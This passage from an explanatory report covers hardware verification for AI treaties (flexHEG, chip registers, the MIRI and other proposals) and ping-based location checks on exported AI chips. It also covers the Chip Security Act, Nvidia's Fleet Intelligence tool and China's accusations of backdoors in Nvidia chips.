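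But Ansari doesn't say when the window will close. One researcher Ansari cites thinks Chinese self-sufficiency is "years if not decades away", while another reports that some Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs. Even the slowest schedule would finish in time if self-sufficiency takes two decades, but if it takes five years, integrated flexHEG will be late and only a retrofit has much chance of being ready.

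The workshop report also favors retrofits, because changes to chip designs take years. Petrie and Aarne think a basic tamper-evident enclosure could be in use within one to three years. Someone would have to install it on chips that are already running, and cloud companies would have to allow that.

### What a treaty could use in the meantime

A treaty wouldn't have to wait for finished flexHEG devices. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, two of them from MIRI. Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 report lists up to a hundred measures, and Scher and colleagues turned some of them into a draft agreement in 2025. The table compares these with Aarne and Petrie's plan and roughly separates what governments could start with from what needs new technology.

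| Plan | Could start at once | Needs new technology |
|---|---|---|
| Aarne and Petrie | Census and register of chips; random inspections; cameras; searches by intelligence agencies | Jointly trusted guarantee processors and enclosures |
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors; cameras; tracking of chip production; factory inspections; satellite surveillance | Checks on the chip; cryptographic proofs of training; off-switches |
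| MIRI's draft agreement | Moving chips to monitored sites; inspectors; cameras; production caps; powering chips down | Checks on the chip; limits on speed and networking; off-switches |

Aarne and Petrie would begin with an international body that quickly adopts a "better-than-nothing" standard. Petrie and colleagues sketch one that would combine confidential computing and a modified network card with locks, seals and cameras. The body would register AI chips, data centers, chip factories and some chipmaking machines, and inspectors would visit them at random. It would count existing chips using the manufacturers' records, and owners might send some back for retrofitting.

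Meanwhile, governments would develop a design they could all trust, either by reviewing an existing one in detail or by creating a new one together. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, two rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor and an enclosure. Every output would pass through both processors, and one enclosure would sit inside the other. This might raise the extra cost from, say, 5 percent of the hardware's cost to 10 percent.

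Each bloc would also have staff in the factories. The chipmaking machines might be locked to the approved design, so making anything else would require the international body's permission. Aarne and Petrie think that a basic version of this oversight could grow fairly quickly, but that high confidence would take longer.

MIRI's draft agreement depends less on new hardware because it restricts the chips more. It is the only one of the eight proposals that would gather chips into monitored facilities. If inspectors couldn't tell what a chip was doing, the operators would turn it off and the inspectors would check that it stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system is technically enough to keep declared chips within the rules. Their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which would be severe if the owners had to shut down a large share of the world's AI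 chips.

In Aarne and Petrie's approach, flexHEG eventually makes the agreement trustworthy, whereas under the draft agreement, better verification would mainly allow more chips to stay on. If the hardware were late, governments could still have a treaty, but they would lose more computing power and have to let foreign inspectors see more of their AI projects. Petrie and colleagues accept that simpler measures could make flexHEG unnecessary if the main governments trusted one another enough.

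None of these plans works well on undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centers to fail first as violations require less computing power. They cite Epoch AI, which used public sources to find the large facilities housing about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China, and hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Governments could do better with manufacturers' sales records, though Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could prove that no secret government data center exists.

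According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. At the rate in Shavit's example, those chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 11 days. A guarantee processor on a registered chip can't detect an unregistered cluster of that size. A register would help more if it began earlier, before more chips passed to unrecorded owners.

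## Location checks on exported chips as a first test

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have continued to evade the rules. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 they had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some members of Congress therefore want exporters to keep verifying where their chips are.

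Location verification is much simpler than flexHEG because it can use signing keys that many AI chips already contain and needs no guarantee processor or sealed enclosure. Its progress gives some idea of how quickly chipmakers and governments act when the engineering is fairly easy.

### Timing a reply

The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server records the delay. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds limits the distance to

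200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away. The true distance is usually well under the limit set by the reply time, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. A smuggler can slow a reply but can't make it travel faster than light in fiber, so they can make a chip seem farther from the server but not nearer. This is a large advantage over GPS, which is easy to fake and whose signals don't get through data center walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

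Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Malaysia to Shenzhen and leaves a computer behind to forward the challenges. The reply still has to come from the chip, about 2,500 km away, which adds at least 25 milliseconds to the response time. But if the smuggler can extract the chip's key, the computer in Malaysia can sign the reply itself, and the check won't detect the move. So location verification also depends on the chip's resistance to physical attack, which is the weakest part of flexHEG.

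Chips can also check on one another. One engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly confirm their neighbors are still there. These checks don't reveal where the systems are, but a smuggler would have to move the whole group together.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software version of the checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a higher IAPS estimate for the landmarks of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. Existing cloud servers might work instead, and a demonstration on H100s used ones that Google rents out.

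### What CSET found

The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It concludes that the government could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that doing so would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have had too little attention.

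Feldgoise explained the comparison in an interview with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The team looked at physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and timed replies, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, met all four of its criteria: verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. CSET would still use inspectors to follow up when a chip's reply was suspicious or missing.

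Accuracy is one limit of location checks. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays CSET's estimate that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart. A signal travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a small unexplained delay matters. An error of 20 miles is often harmless for export controls, which depend on the country the chip is in. It would be a bigger problem for a treaty inspector trying to match each chip to a declared building.

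A ping also can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and the chips will pass every location check because they are in Malaysia. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate also leaves out this kind of remote use. FlexHEG is partly meant to address it by checking the computation a chip runs as well as the chip itself.

The signing can happen in software, firmware or hardware. According to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, CSET found software the cheapest and least secure option. Hardware was the most secure, but it can't cover chips already sold. CSET recommended firmware as a compromise. FlexHEG's designers face much the same choice between retrofits and new chips.

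CSET also recommends that one body be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and that a certified third party operate the system's servers. Smuggled chips often pass through shell companies that later disappear, so a system that relied on buyers to report on themselves would miss many smuggling cases.

### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Republican Representative Bill Huizenga and Democratic Representative Bill Foster were among those behind the House version. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would have required high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It also covered a top gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5090, according to heise online's *Nvidia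 working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*.

The bill gained support over the next year and a half. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, reported that the bill had 9 sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, also backs the bill, as does *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary published by the conservative Heritage Foundation.

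The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill with longer deadlines in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares these with the original deadlines. The last column shows the latest dates if the bill becomes law in December 2026 with the committee's deadlines unchanged.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
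| Security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if judged appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

The March text would let the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of mechanism, including "periodic" on-site audits, so it doesn't require pings. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that a data center could move incriminating chips out before a scheduled audit. He prefers random audits, as in nuclear inspections. A chip that failed a check would keep working. The exporter would have to tell Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which would then have to find the chip.

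Supporters are now trying to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. On November 30 the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said the final defense bill should include restrictions to keep advanced technology from China.

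On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills for the defense package, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says there are three bills and that Scott's was the last approval needed. The Chip Security Act is very likely one of them, since it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the package in November. As of December 5 it isn't law, and the final text may differ from the committee's.

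### What the chip industry says

Nvidia's public objection has mostly been about trust. In August 2025, after China accused it of hiding controls in its chips, the company said the chips had "no backdoors, no kill switches, no spyware" and called a kill switch "an open invitation to disaster". Transformer reports that Nvidia sees the arguments over backdoors and tracking as the same problem. Foreign customers who suspect that the US government can access their chips may buy from someone else.

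The Chip Security Act doesn't require a kill switch. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that rules out reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as kill switches and geofencing. But Nvidia's customers have some reason to wonder what will come next. Reuters reported that Foster had earlier planned a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from booting, and Foster now says that legislation requiring licenses to operate advanced GPUs will follow in the new year. Such a requirement would be close to the offline licensing that flexHEG's designers discuss, and it would work much like a kill switch because chips would stop without a license.

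In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other industry groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards first, and warned that the rules could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals". In March 2026 the association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

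R Street, a free-market think tank, also warns of security risks. The part of the chip that would sign the replies exists to protect the customer's data, and connecting it to a worldwide tracking network gives attackers a new way in. They could also flood the landmark servers with traffic or interfere with the delays. Such interference could cause many false alarms, but it couldn't make a chip in China appear to be near a server in Singapore, because extra delay only makes a chip seem farther away. The risk to customers' data is harder to dismiss, and it would depend on how carefully Nvidia wrote the firmware.

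Foster, who once designed computer chips as a particle physicist, says Nvidia was more positive in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) summarizes Foster's November interview with MIT Technology Review. He said the company's representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, and it lets companies comply through inspections, which are obviously feasible. So we can't tell from his remark alone whether Nvidia thinks pings would work well against a determined smuggler.

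Nvidia's own software is better evidence. In December 2025, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the company had built an optional update that could indicate which country a chip was in, using the chip's confidential computing features and the delay in communicating with servers. Nvidia released the update as part of Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers use to monitor the performance of large numbers of GPUs. The report came about seven months after Cotton introduced the bill and three months before the industry association called the mandates untested.

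On November 30, 2026, Nvidia went further and said it would require Fleet Intelligence for non-U.S. "neoclouds," companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. They will have to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Voltgrid News reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips Epoch AI counts worldwide, though that count includes other makers' chips.

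Nvidia hasn't given a start date, listed the chips covered or explained what will happen to a cloud company that refuses. Its attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which leaves out the H100s and H200s. The chips' operators hold the location data, whereas CSET would prefer an independent body to run the system. This should work well enough for an honest cloud company that wants to show its records to BIS, but BIS can't audit a shell company that has resold the chips and disappeared.

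Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he admitted to Scott that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and was strengthening its safeguards.

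In his opening statement, Scott complained of smuggling and of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Location checks would help only with the smuggling. On November 16, the Commerce Department announced a separate rule for remote use, which Nvidia says it will apply worldwide.

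### How China reacted

In late July 2025, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. They alleged that Nvidia's chips had sophisticated backdoors, including technology for "tracking and positioning" and for "remote shutdown". The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, asked Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over supporting documents. Nvidia immediately denied the allegations.

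The Chinese statement attributed the discovery to American AI experts, according to a reader's quotation of it in the comments on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). American researchers and lawmakers had publicly discussed adding both features, but that doesn't show that anyone had found them in a chip. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that, a few days after the summons, a senior US official said possible "software or physical changes" to improve location tracking were under discussion. The suspicion therefore concerned a real American plan, even if the H20 had neither feature.

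China still allowed some purchases of Nvidia chips. In January 2026 it let three of its largest technology companies buy the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Washington Examiner. By November several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000 H200s. But about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026).

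It is hard to tell how much of this caution comes from fear of tracking. Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and an accusation of backdoors helps with that whether or not officials believe it. The purchases it did allow suggest that Beijing can set security worries aside when companies badly need computing power. Buyers also kept purchasing smuggled Nvidia chips after the accusation, though an active location check would make such chips less attractive.

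### What carries over to flexHEG

Most of the delay so far has had little to do with engineering. In one estimate, IAPS said a systematic rollout of location checks could take as little as six months. If the Chip Security Act passes this month with its current deadlines, exporters may have until December 2027 to comply, 31 months after Cotton introduced it. Nvidia wrote its software much faster than Congress has moved on the bill, but left it optional for about a year and announced the first requirement just before its chief executive had to appear before the Senate. Chipmakers can evidently act quickly under pressure, but they would need to start work on flexHEG years before they face that pressure.

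FlexHEG would also take longer once work started. Fleet Intelligence is software that uses keys Nvidia had already built into its chips. Distributing it to 100,000 GPUs doesn't show that anyone can seal a 1,200-watt chip, design a guarantee processor that rival governments trust, or check thousands of chips' work against a rule. It overlaps most with the simplest version of flexHEG, in which existing chips sign records of their work and inspectors look for tampering. Wider use of location checks would at least test whether the signing keys stay secure when smugglers have a strong financial reason to steal them.

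China's reaction matters more for flexHEG than for export controls. The United States can track exported chips without China's consent, and American officials who want to keep the chips out of China may not mind if Beijing then refuses them. But a treaty needs both sides to keep the hardware installed. FlexHEG's open design is meant to avoid the suspicion that met the H20. That might work if China helped design it from the beginning, but it would be much harder if the first version came from an American law against smuggling chips to China, even if engineers later opened the design.

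The House committee's text would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. A later treaty could use that record directly, and Rehman wants to make it compulsory because treaty inspectors could start from it. They would still need another source for the chips that American companies install at home and those that China makes for itself.
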